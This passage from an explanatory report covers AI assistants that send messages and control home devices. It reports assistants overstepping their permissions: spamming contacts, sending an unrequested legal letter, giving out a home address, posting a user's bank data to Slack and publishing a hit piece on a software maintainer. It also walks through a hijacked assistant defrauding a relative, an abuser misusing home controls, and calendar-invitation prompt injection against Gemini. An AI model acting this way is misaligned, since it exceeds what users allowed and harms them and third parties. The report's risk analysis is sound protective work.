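| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who thought a chatbot had written the email rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than people who thought he had written it himself, which is a very large gap. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of the people told about the chatbot thought less of Alex than the average person in the other group. One participant imagined being "very upset and hurt" that a friend hadn't taken the time to thank them himself.

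People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as favourably as people told that Alex had written every word. Even those who knew it could be either were not very suspicious. Zhu and Molnar treat their impression as a weighted average of the two certain cases, which gives the implied chance that a chatbot wrote the email:

(0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.20

So the participants judged Alex as if there were a one-in-five chance that an AI had done the writing. Yet 46 per cent of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. On average, they guessed that only 34 per cent of the people close to them had ever done so.

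The scenarios were imaginary. In them, Alex sent the chatbot's text unchanged, so lighter use of AI would probably harm a sender less. Participants answered in late 2024, and people may have become more suspicious since. Still, the results suggest that undisclosed AI drafting can do a lot of damage once the recipient finds out, but does little visible damage before then.

Other research is less discouraging. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found that labelling a text as AI-assisted made no significant difference to how recipients perceived its tone, clarity or intent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and Molnar, who asked about the sender rather than the text. A recipient can find a thank-you note warm and still think less of the friend who had AI generate it.

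Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. A woman called Kelly nearly cried with gratitude when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. The interviewees may have been unusually sympathetic, because all of them had used AI for advice on communication. But Kelly's mother was also working harder at the relationship. An assistant that answers a mother's texts while her daughter is in a meeting is closer to the case of Alex, who appeared to have avoided that work.

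People may object to a message from someone's assistant even when nobody hides that the assistant wrote it. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that many staff connect ChatGPT to Slack, and that people "really don't like" requests for help from a colleague's ChatGPT, though they would happily do the same work if the colleague asked.

### Messages that the user never wanted

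In early 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage. The assistant sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. These details come from Boyd himself, but OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, didn't dispute them in the comments Bloomberg published. He said the software was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks. Since Boyd is a software engineer, his experience suggests that technical skill isn't enough protection.

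A single plausible letter is harder to disown than a flood of texts, which any recipient can see is a malfunction. OpenClaw sent an insurer a legal rebuttal that its user hadn't requested, and this seems to have led the company to reopen its investigation, judging by a similar case in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. That helped the user, but he hadn't chosen to have the argument or checked what the letter claimed. If the letter had given a wrong date or sum, the insurer could have treated the error as his own false statement.

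It isn't always clear whether the user approved a message. The Korea Herald's *AI sent message without consent?* describes a Gemini user who was discussing a hypothetical smuggling plot at dawn when the assistant texted a colleague the user barely knew. Google said the user may have answered "yes" when Gemini asked whether to send it. In a long conversation, an assistant can easily mistake a "yes" to one question for the answer to another. A separate button, shown with the recipient's name and the full text, would prevent some of these accidents.

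Lasting permission is a bigger weakness. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a low price with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address without telling Robb. The buyer drove for 30 minutes and arrived late in the evening, while Robb was out. At 9:27, an automatic reply from Robb's account told the buyer, "Yep, I'm here!" The buyer waited, then left angry. Muse told Robb what had happened only afterwards, according to TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again*.

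Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Muse to Marketplace, where he had saved his pickup address. He assumed that Muse would still check before accepting an offer or sharing the address, according to *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report. He and the buyer later made amends, but he pointed out that the same mistake could send a stranger to the home of someone more vulnerable.

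If one permission covers all messages on a website, an assistant can answer "Where do you live?" without asking the user, just as it can answer "Is it still for sale?" Meta could let Muse say whether an item is still for sale without asking, and require approval before it gives an address, accepts an offer or makes a claim about where the user is. Muse would still have to recognise those messages correctly, but Robb would have had a chance to stop the sale.

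### Private information sent to the wrong people

Shane Mac's two Grok Bots exposed his finances to colleagues in a post under his name on his company's Slack. One bot, "Personal CFO", could read his bank accounts, and the other, "Chief of Staff", was linked to the Slack. The post showed his bank balances, building costs for his house, and his recurring payments for Netflix and car insurance. Other executives could see it for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian report that cites the technology site t3n.

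Personal CFO had no access to Slack, but it could exchange information with the other Bot. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the cloud computer the two Bots shared. Mac also said his assistant had confused chat groups with similar names. These explanations are compatible, since the shared computer let the data pass from one Bot to the other and the confusion over names sent it to the wrong audience.

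Mac's statements about his own part are harder to reconcile. He wrote that the assistant had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", but also that nobody had asked for the post. He may have meant that he had asked for a regular summary for himself but never told either Bot to publish it. He disconnected his personal accounts, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

Read-only access couldn't prevent this. To protect Mac's privacy, the software would have needed a rule limiting where it could send bank data, such as a ban on posting it in a work chat. SpaceXAI requires the user to press Send before a scheduled email goes out, but that rule would not have helped because this was a Slack post.

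An assistant can also reveal other people's secrets. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, said a start-up founder emailed him about a possible acquisition and named a rival bidder and its price. A second email, supposedly from the founder's "browser AI agent", apologised for disclosing confidential information. Deccan Herald's *AI Business Secrets* reports that some readers suspected a bluff by a human who wanted the rival's offer to leak. People outside the start-up could not easily tell whether an assistant was involved. Because people can now blame an assistant for their own words, they are also less likely to be believed when an assistant really is responsible.

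### From a hijacked inbox to a relative's payment

A criminal who takes over an assistant, through hidden instructions or stolen access, can exploit its owner's relationships as well as accounts. Suppose Nadia's assistant can read and send her email. A criminal could use it to defraud her father as follows.

1. The criminal gains control of the assistant.
2. It searches her inbox and finds that she is abroad, that she is about to rent a flat and that her father has lent her money before.
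3. It writes to him from her real address, in an existing conversation, asking for £900 towards a deposit due that day.
4. He checks the address, which is correct, and recognises her way of writing.
5. He asks where the flat is. The assistant finds the answer in her email and replies.
6. He sends the money to the account in the message. Nadia learns of it when he asks whether it arrived.

The usual advice to look for odd spelling or an unfamiliar address would not have helped him. Asking a personal question to check her identity would also fail if the answer was in her inbox. Calling her on a number he already has would probably work, because the criminal would also have to control her phone or imitate her voice. In Britain, his bank would normally have to reimburse him because the fraudster deceived him directly.

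There is evidence for the early steps of impersonation through an assistant. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that many OpenClaw users had left the assistant's control page open to the internet. Outsiders could read all the credentials stored there and use them to impersonate the users, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The security firm Hudson Rock also found malware that had copied an entire OpenClaw configuration file from an infected computer. TechRadar notes that anyone with such a file can run the assistant as if they were its owner.

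On this evidence, criminals could credibly use a hijacked assistant to defraud its user's contacts, but neither of these reports identifies a friend or relative who paid. A real case could also go unrecognised. Nadia's father, for example, would probably report a hacked email account, and the bank might never ask whether an assistant had written the messages.

### People who never agreed to deal with an assistant

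Amanda Williamson of Deloitte told NZ Herald that a user who connects an inbox is deciding for every friend, relative and colleague who might write to them. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* describes one of Meta's examples, in which Muse plans a dinner party around friends' dietary restrictions from earlier gatherings. The friends may be glad of a safe meal, but they shared their allergies with their host and not with Meta.

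Jason Aten, a writer for Inc., said that Muse read his text messages after he had explicitly refused access, and that he found it had copied a large part of his message history to Meta's servers. The messages it used included some from his podcast co-host and his editor, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission*. Meta's spokesman said the feature works only if the user turns on both an Apple security setting and a Messages connection in Muse. Aten denies granting these permissions, and it is unclear from the published accounts who is right.

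An assistant can also waste a stranger's time. Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. The courier complained to Sanjeed that Faff was "calling me every single minute" and that he couldn't do his work, according to Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp*. Disclosure didn't help the courier, who knew the calls came from AI, but a cap on repeated calls would have.

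An assistant can also impersonate people who have never used it. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes a fake dating profile that OpenClaw made with a real person's photographs. The summary is AI-generated and names nobody, so it is weak evidence.

The best-documented attack on an outsider came from an OpenClaw assistant with its own accounts. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an account called MJ Rathbun. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the assistant behind the account published a post that named him and accused him of "gatekeeping".

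The assistant's owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reviewing the post. But the owner had often answered the assistant's questions with instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the assistant acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are a victim's estimates, though he gives evidence for each.

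About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the assistant's side, generally from people who had followed a link to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations from him that it later admitted AI had fabricated. Giving an assistant its own accounts protects its owner's name and private data, but it can leave the victim with nobody to hold responsible. If MJ Rathbun had written from its owner's account, Shambaugh would at least have known whom to ask for a correction.

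### Labels, approval and the comparison with secretaries

A label such as "sent by Nadia's assistant" would let recipients decide how much to trust a message. The main objection is that people have long signed letters their secretaries wrote without telling the recipients, few of whom feel deceived.

Comparing the assistant to a secretary is fair for routine mail and for any message the user reads and approves. It is less convincing for personal messages, because few people ever asked a secretary to console a friend. *From Content to Strategy* suggests that help with wording can be welcome even in personal messages. A secretary also knows that bank balances don't belong in a staff newsletter and can lose her job for putting them there, but no person exercises that judgement when an assistant sends a message nobody has read.

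Senders have little reason to label a message as AI-written if recipients will think less of them for it. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that when a writer's use of AI was less intentional, readers thought disclosure more necessary but writers thought it less necessary. If this carries over to assistants, users will be least willing to label the messages that recipients most want labelled. Makers of assistants would therefore have to add labels by default.

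Labeling messages that no person read before they were sent would be more useful than labeling every message that AI had touched. The broader label would soon mean very little, because it would appear whether the AI had corrected a comma or invented an apology. Grok Bot already follows a similar practice on phone calls, where it identifies itself as a virtual assistant.

Assistants need both labels and user approval, because a label shows the recipient that an assistant wrote the message, and approval gives the user a chance to stop a leak. Approval matters most when a message goes to a new recipient or contains private information, a promise or a request for money. Routine replies could go out with a label after a short delay in which the user can cancel. A hijacked assistant might omit its label, so software outside the model should add it. A criminal who has stolen the user's email password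 could still send unlabelled messages in the user's name.

### When a message binds the user

A contract usually needs an offer and an acceptance, and courts judge both by how a reasonable recipient would understand them. A seller who clearly says "yes" has normally accepted, even if they privately didn't intend to sell. An invitation to a birthday party creates no contract, because people don't usually intend social arrangements to be legally binding.

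Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed what it did. So a user can't escape a deal merely by showing that an assistant accepted it. But the other side must show that the acceptance is legally the user's act, which depends largely on the authority the user gave the assistant or appeared to give it.

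If Robb's sale had happened in an American state, the buyer would have had a good argument that Robb had agreed to sell, because the acceptance came from Robb's account and he had let Muse deal with buyers. Robb could reply that he had never allowed it to accept so low a price, but the buyer couldn't have known that. The buyer could probably claim only the extra cost of a similar keyboard elsewhere, which would be small, but the difference on a used car might be large enough to justify a lawsuit.

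The user has a better defence if the other side knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. A buyer who gets an assistant to accept $1 for a working car can't reasonably think the owner agreed. A label saying that the assistant may discuss prices but can't accept offers could also help. Some transactions, such as the sale of a house, need a signed document, though an electronic signature can count.

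If a criminal hijacks the assistant, the user normally has an even stronger defence, because the criminal's message isn't her act. She could lose that protection if her own conduct led the other person to rely on the message, for example if she saw it and let him go ahead. A user's conduct could also remove her protection when the assistant makes a mistake. If Robb had learned the price Muse agreed and then taken the buyer's money, he would probably have adopted the deal, even if Muse had no authority to make it.

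## How control of home devices can lead to physical harm

An assistant that controls home devices can cause harm that a refund or apology cannot undo, such as carbon monoxide poisoning. Its mistakes also affect people who never chose to use it. If it turns off the heating by mistake, everyone in the house gets cold, including any babies.

Most wrong commands do no harm, because someone notices in time or the device has a safeguard that works without software. How dangerous a device is depends largely on how good that safeguard is.

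### Device by device

| Device | Wrong command | Possible harm | Physical safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | Unlock at night, or lock while someone is outside | Burglary, or a person stuck in the cold | A separate bolt, a mechanical key |
| Garage door | Open an empty house, or close on someone | Burglary, crushing | A light beam and automatic reversal |
| Window | Open | Burglary, a child's fall | A restrictor that limits the gap |
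| Heating | Turn off in winter | Hypothermia, burst pipes | Frost protection, a dial on the wall |
| Boiler | Heat the water too much | Scalding | A cut-off, a mixing valve |
| Oven | Start with something inside | Fire | A cut-off, a remote-start button on the oven |
| Camera | Switch off, or share the pictures | Burglary, stalking | A shutter, the plug |
| Burglar alarm | Disarm | An unnoticed break-in | The locks |
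| Carbon monoxide detector | Silence, or change the settings | Poisoning | Its own sensor, battery and siren |

If an assistant unlocks the front door at 2 am, a thief who tries the handle can walk in. If it locks the door while someone is putting out the rubbish in January, that person could be stuck in the cold unless they have a keypad code or have left a key with a neighbour. In 2017, a faulty update disabled the keypads on about 500 locks made by LockState, many of them in homes rented through Airbnb, and owners had to use metal keys. Most smart locks have a knob on the inside that turns by hand, so a wrong command shouldn't trap anybody in a fire. A lock that needs a key on both sides lacks this protection.

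US rules have long required new garage-door openers to protect people from being trapped, usually with automatic reversal and a light beam near the floor. These stop the door from crushing a child but don't stop it from opening for a burglar, who can then enter the house if the inner door is unlocked. An open motorized window can also let in a burglar, or let a toddler fall from an upper floor. A restrictor prevents both if it physically limits how far the motor can open the window.

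Loss of heating causes harm more slowly. If an assistant turns off the heating while an elderly parent is still upstairs, the rooms cool overnight, the parent may not notice or be able to work the thermostat, and after a day or two hypothermia becomes a danger. Many thermostats turn the heating back on at around 5°C to keep pipes from freezing, but this is far too cold for the parent. The World Health Organization recommends at least 18°C indoors in cold weather. An assistant can also easily send the wrong command. In *go-google-home-mcp*, a hobbyist's program listed on pkg.go.dev that connects assistants to Google's thermostats, "off" is one of four ordinary modes.

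A boiler's cut-off shuts down the burner before the water boils, but water at 60°C can scald a child within seconds. A mixing valve that adds cold water before the tap gives better protection against scalds. An oven's cut-off also doesn't prevent every danger, because a plastic chopping board left inside will melt or burn at a normal baking temperature. In 2019, The Verge reported that several June smart ovens had heated to about 400°F (200°C) overnight, which the company blamed on accidental taps in its app. Some ovens prevent this by requiring someone to press a button on the appliance before each remote start.

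Carbon monoxide has no smell, so a sleeping person relies entirely on the detector. Users can change alarm settings for Google's Nest Protect remotely, according to nextpit's *Google Home adds Nest Protect*. A detector with its own sensor and siren will still sound if the assistant fails, unless somebody has silenced it. A user may also stop checking the detector and rely on the assistant to pass on its alerts. If the assistant mistakes a warning for a low-battery notice and saves it for the morning summary, the family may not get up in time to escape.

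Safety cut-offs prevent settings that would be dangerous for anyone, but not ordinary settings that are dangerous for a particular person, such as a bedroom at 10°C for someone aged 90. An assistant is most likely to cause this second kind of harm, because its command is within the device's normal range.

### What Google lets outside assistants control

On 16 September 2026, Google opened a connection called Home MCP to outside assistants (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*). It uses the Model Context Protocol, the open standard that Schwab plans to use for bank balances. Google says in its developer newsletter that any assistant able to use the protocol, such as Claude or OpenClaw, can interact with all the devices and event history in a Google Home.

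AI Central divides an assistant's access into four parts: listing every room and device, reading each device's current state, controlling devices and analysing past events. The assistant can't create automations, which are routines that run on a schedule or a trigger, so an attacker who hijacks it can't use the connection to leave behind a routine that opens a window every night. Data on familiar faces from Nest cameras needs separate permission from a household manager.

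Google bars assistants from sensitive actions "like unlocking doors" and limits how fast they can send commands. According to AI Central, assistants can't unlock doors whatever other permissions the user has granted. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* adds that they can't open garage doors or disarm alarms. Google's newsletter gives only unlocking doors as an example, so the evidence for the garage door and alarm restrictions is weaker.

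Google's bar on unlocking doors is strong protection because Google's computers enforce it, so the request fails even if a hijacked assistant makes it. Google doesn't mention a similar bar on locking doors or turning off heating. If the connection allows locking, an assistant could lock someone out by mistake and then be unable to unlock the door. Google also warns that connecting an assistant may lead to "unexpected or even undesired behavior".

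The bar also covers only this connection. The same OpenClaw assistant could reach a lock through Apple's HomeKit or through Home Assistant, a popular open-source system for running a home. By default, Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* makes every set of tools available, including one that can "perform any action", though this needs an administrator's account. A narrower set limits the assistant to devices the user has chosen to share. There is also a read-only setting, but it is off by default, and it doesn't apply to connections made through the separate web address that each set of tools has. Claude still asks the user's permission before it uses any of the tools.

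A cautious user can restrict access to home devices more tightly than the default settings do. Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices* explains how to block ordinary apps linked to Google Home from controlling whole types of device, such as locks, including any the household buys later. Similarly, a user could let an assistant control the lights but not the thermostat.

### PINs and voice commands

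Companies began restricting voice unlocking because early voice assistants accepted commands from almost anyone. In 2017, a Burger King television advertisement deliberately activated Google speakers in viewers' homes. iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication* explains that Apple's early HomePod speakers couldn't tell voices apart, so a thief could in theory have asked Siri through a window to unlock the door. Apple therefore required the owner to authenticate on an iPhone or another Apple device.

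In experiments published in 2020, Takeshi Sugawara of Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed that an attacker could silently send commands to a voice assistant by aiming a flickering laser at its microphone, which responds to the light as if it were speech. The attack worked from up to 110 metres away, and weak authentication would let an attacker unlock front doors and open garages. It needs careful aim and a clear view of the microphone, so it was probably never practical for ordinary burglars. But it showed that a platform shouldn't treat a command as proof that the owner is present.

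Amazon's Alexa can't unlock a door by voice until the owner enables the feature in the app and sets a four-digit PIN, according to the lock maker Schlage. Someone must say the PIN each time, and three wrong attempts turn the feature off, so a stranger guessing at random would have a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting it right. *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands* describes a similar PIN for opening the garage and disarming the alarm. Amazon also has a setting for its earbuds and smart glasses that blocks responses about home devices while the phone is locked. But Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa* notes that this setting isn't available with Alexa+, the newer version built on language models.

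Apple relies on an unlocked phone instead of a spoken code. Apple's *Control your home with Siri* says Siri can't control some accessories while the user's device is locked. eufy's *Apple Home Feature Guide* says Siri can open eufy locks only from an unlocked iPhone, not from a HomePod.

The Austrian lock maker Nuki says that Google Home voice commands currently can't operate its locks, because of the switch to Gemini and a problem with the PIN step. Google says that its Gemini phone app can't perform some actions on security devices such as gates, cameras, locks and garage doors. That list doesn't include windows or boilers, which researchers operated in their 2025 attack on Gemini.

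These checks work only if people don't bypass them. In *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry* (2025), an Apple customer complains about having to unlock an iPhone every time and asks about using "dummy switches" instead. The system treats a dummy switch as harmless, but turning it on triggers a routine that opens the garage. An assistant with permission to operate switches could then open the garage. A PIN protects a door from a stranger outside, but if the owner saves it in the assistant's memory for convenience, someone who hijacks the assistant may be able to use it.

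### Partners and former partners

A PIN does not protect against someone who already knows it. In 2018, Diana Freed and colleagues at Cornell published interviews and focus groups with 89 people, including survivors of domestic abuse and professionals who help them. They found that many abusers needed no technical skill because they often had a valid login or had set up the account themselves, and used the same controls as any other user.

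A New York Times report that year on abuse through connected home devices drew on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers and others. One woman's air conditioner kept switching off, another's door code changed every day, and a third heard the doorbell ring when nobody was there. Also that year, a British court jailed a man who had eavesdropped on his estranged wife through the tablet that controlled the family's heating and lights. These cases came before today's assistants, so they show that people abuse this kind of access, but not that assistants have made such abuse more common.

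An assistant could make such abuse much easier, because the abuser would not have to watch hours of recordings. In one of Google's examples for Home MCP, a parent asks what the children did after school and receives a summary from every camera. A former partner could ask the same system who visited last night and when the bedroom light went out.

Suppose a couple separates and he moves out but keeps his access to the home. The abuse could go as follows.

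1. He connects his own assistant to the home's devices, using his valid login.
2. It tells him each evening when she came home and whether she is alone.
3. He tells it to turn the heating down whenever she is in and to restore it when she leaves.
4. She calls an engineer, who finds nothing wrong with the boiler.
5. He learns from the cameras which evenings she spends alone, and goes to the house.

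If a man uses a home assistant he controls to abuse his partner, none of the usual limits on the assistant would protect her, and it may be working exactly as its maker intended. Requests for approval go to him, and read-only access still lets him watch her. A signed record of commands could help her prove what happened, but only if she can obtain it.

Google lets owners give an "Admin" role to partners who help manage the home and a more limited "Member" role to others, according to Android Authority. 9to5Google reports that Members can see the history of cameras, locks and people's presence only if they have been granted access to activity. Google also lets one home manager change app permissions that another set up, so a woman who is a manager could do this if she finds her former partner's assistant connected. If he controls the account, she may have to reset each device. Domestic abuse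 specialists often advise planning this carefully, because losing access can alert an abuser and make him more dangerous.

For *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) interviewed 13 pairs of parents and teenagers, then asked each pair to design assistants together. The families liked the idea of a household manager that would help prevent accidents and fraud, but they wanted separate assistants with limits on what each could share. The study shows what a small group of families hoped for, not whether an assistant would prevent accidents. The teenagers wanted to decide what their parents learned, which shows that surveillance can be a problem even in families without abuse.

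### Whether the assistant would refuse

A language model might refuse to help an abuser, but one experiment suggests that it is least likely to refuse at the start of a conversation. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) wrote 400 requests asking an assistant to do something harmful, such as invade someone's privacy or gain unauthorised access. They spread the requests across 16 simulated settings, each with its own tools. The assistant completed between zero and 20 ordinary tasks in the same setting before it received the harmful request. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether the assistant had done, or tried to do, what was asked.

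All seven models became safer after ordinary work. The figures are averages over three runs and show how often each model acted safely.

| Model | No earlier tasks | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 53% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 62% | 72% | 75% |
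| Gemma 4 26B | 83% | 90% | 92% |

To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation. When they kept the ordinary requests but replaced the Llama 70B model's answers with agreeable phrases such as "Sure, I can help", its safety rate after 20 tasks rose to 86 per cent. When they kept its answers but replaced the requests with random text, the rate was 26 per cent. The ordinary requests therefore seem to matter more than the model's own answers. The researchers hypothesise that these requests gradually put the model into the role of a careful assistant.

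They recommend that an assistant complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it meets a risky request. A former partner has no reason to assign those tasks first and can start a new conversation at any time, so the maker would have to build them into the assistant. Even then, the safest model tested acted harmfully on about one in ten requests.

The results are only indirect evidence about homes. Sun and colleagues pooled all 16 settings, with 25 requests from each, so a smart-home setting could account for only about 6 per cent of the total. They tested openly available models, and the strongest commercial ones may refuse more often. But harmful commands to home devices could be harder to refuse than the requests in the test, because they can look ordinary. Unlike a request to break into someone's account, "set the bedroom to 12 degrees" sounds normal unless the assistant knows who is in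 the bedroom and why the

temperature is being changed.

### Faulty locks and crowbars

Connected devices were failing long before assistants controlled them. In January 2016, a software fault drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left owners without heating. *A smart lock opens the front door* (Rojas, 2026) gives the example of 11 flaws that the security firm NCC Group found in Nuki's products. One let a nearby device send unauthorised commands to the lock. Another let attackers intercept network traffic because the products didn't properly check what they were communicating with. Nuki learned of the flaws in April 2022 and released fixes that June, so the flaws endanger only owners who never updated their locks.

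The sceptics are probably right that assistants will cause few extra burglaries by opening doors. A burglar has to go to the house anyway, and forcing a back window with a crowbar may take him less than a minute. If he hijacked 1,000 assistants by email, nearly all of them would be in homes too far away to rob. A hijacked camera might be more useful to him because it would show when the house was empty, and Google's bar on unlocking doesn't prevent that.

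Someone who wants to frighten or hurt many people can remotely turn off 1,000 boilers during a cold spell, which he couldn't do with a crowbar. A former partner may want to make the victim doubt her own memory, and breaking a window wouldn't achieve that. An assistant can also cause harm by mistake, even when no criminal is involved.

### No confirmed injury so far

As of late November 2026, no one is publicly confirmed to have been injured because an assistant built on a language model controlled a home device. Such injuries remain a reasonable prediction, because researchers have shown that a stranger can make one of these assistants operate a window and a boiler, and partners' abuse of connected homes is well documented.

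The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety because few homes have been exposed for long. Home MCP began as a trial for Americans on Google's $20-a-month plan, and users have to set up a developer project first. Even if 100,000 connected homes went a year without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about three injuries a year per 100,000 homes, at 95 per cent confidence.

To calculate a reliable injury rate, researchers would need the number of connected homes and the number of injuries in which an assistant sent the command. Device makers could help them count those injuries by recording whether each command came from an assistant, an app, a schedule or a person using the wall control, and by keeping the records long enough for investigators to check. Hospital staff who treat an elderly man for hypothermia have little reason to ask what turned off his heating. The US Consumer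 Product Safety Commission has long collected injury reports from a sample of emergency departments, and it could add a question about remote control. Fire services could ask the same question about oven fires, and insurers could ask it about burglaries without forced entry.

Researchers would need to count abuse separately, because many victims never go to hospital and may not know that an assistant is involved. When callers say their devices are behaving strangely, domestic abuse helplines could ask who set up the accounts and which apps can control the devices. If the makers' records then showed that an assistant had sent the commands, researchers could compare those homes with similar ones where the abuser used an ordinary app. They could then find out whether assistants make the abuse more frequent or only easier to carry out.

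## Whether severity grows with the assistant's control

Each permission a user gives an assistant either leaves the worst possible outcome the same or makes it worse. If she connects her boiler to an assistant that could previously only shop, for example, it could now leave her house freezing in January. But an assistant with many permissions is often no more dangerous than one with few, because a single permission with a high limit can allow more damage than dozens of small ones. Two permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together.

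### Scores for the Gemini attacks

After hijacking Gemini with calendar invitations, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for the car industry, to rate how much each attack could hurt the user. They rated each attack's impact on four factors and kept only the highest rating.

| Impact | Money | Disruption | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | None | None | None |
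| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to undo | Slight distress | Non-sensitive data leaks |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Some effort to undo | Serious distress, or a small physical change such as lights going off | Approximate location leaks |
| Severe | Under $10,000 | Great effort to undo | A physical change that invites further harm, such as an open window | Important data leaks, such as calendar events |
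| Critical | Over $10,000 | A lost capability, such as a stolen account | Threat to life | Emails, passwords or live video leak |

Likelihood was scored separately, as the average of six factors that each run from 0 to 3. Nearly all the attacks scored 3 on three factors because they needed only a laptop, could happen at any time and took less than a day to prepare. They scored 2 on the other three because they needed only a computing graduate's skills, required the victim's email address and relied on a common request such as "what are my next events?"

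(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

The attacker sends the same kind of invitation whether the aim is to delete a meeting or open a window, so the likelihood score stays at 2.5 (2.4 or more counts as "very likely") and only the impact changes. Phishing has a slightly lower likelihood score because the victim also has to type in personal details.

The researchers then combined the two ratings in a matrix. These are three of its five rows.

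| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The first row gives the following results for five of the attacks.

| Action by the hijacked assistant | Highest factor | Impact | Risk |
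|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a calendar event | Disruption | Minor | Medium |
| Starts the boiler | Safety | Moderate | High |
| Leaks meeting titles | Privacy | Severe | Very high |
| Opens a window | Privacy | Critical | Critical |
| Leaks emails | Privacy | Critical | Critical |

These scores support the view that an assistant's authority determines how bad a hijacking can be, but not a simple ranking in which acting is worse than reading. The email leak needs only an inbox and a web browser, yet it rates higher than the boiler. The researchers rated the burglary risk from the window as severe, and the window reached critical only because someone could photograph the user at home through it.

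Nassi and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the threats were high risk or worse, but ten out of 14 is 71 per cent. Their figure would be right if they counted the video attack twice, once from a calendar invitation and once from an email, making it 11 out of 15.

### How defences changed the scores

The researchers then rescored the attacks, assuming developers had adopted a set of defences. An attacker would now need a cluster of specialised processors (1), a doctorate-level understanding of AI (1), inside knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). The other two factors stayed the same.

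(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

That made every attack "unlikely". Six risks fell to medium, including the open window and the leaked emails. Four fell to low, including the boiler, and four to very low, including the deleted event.

The improvement is uncertain. Nassi and colleagues scored their own list of defences, which only partly overlaps with those Google said it had deployed. The new score is also just below 1.2, the threshold for "moderately likely". If an attacker needed only one powerful server instead of a cluster, the equipment score would rise to 2 and the average to 1.33, making all six medium risks high.

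The defences didn't change any of the impact ratings, because they make an attack harder to carry out but don't make a successful one, such as opening a window, less dangerous. The researchers also recommend an undo button, which could reduce the damage, but they left it out of the new scores because it doesn't prevent the attack.

### Problems with the scoring

The ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring the gaps between them. A loss of $101 rates higher than a loss of $99, while losses of $11,000 and $1 million get the same rating. The researchers describe risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, but nobody can multiply "severe" by "unlikely", so the matrix is a table of judgements.

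Using the highest factor instead of an average keeps three mild ratings from offsetting a deadly one, but it ignores harms that add up. An attack that costs the user $900, reveals her location and leaves her badly distressed is rated only moderate, the same as one that turns off her lights. If the researchers rate 200 unwanted purchases of $90 separately, each one is minor, even though together they cost $18,000.

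The likelihood score, by contrast, can be too high, because an average can hide an obstacle that would stop most attackers. An attack that required knowing the assistant's secret internal design would score 0 for knowledge, but with 3 on the other five factors it would still average 2.5 and count as very likely. None of the six factors measures how often an attempted attack succeeds.

Other researchers have tried to avoid some of these problems. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which deals with assistants inside companies, sorts tools into four classes of severity, gives each class a weight and counts the tools in each class. This method accounts for many small dangers. But depending on the weights, an assistant with 30 minor tools could score worse than one with a single tool that can empty a bank account.

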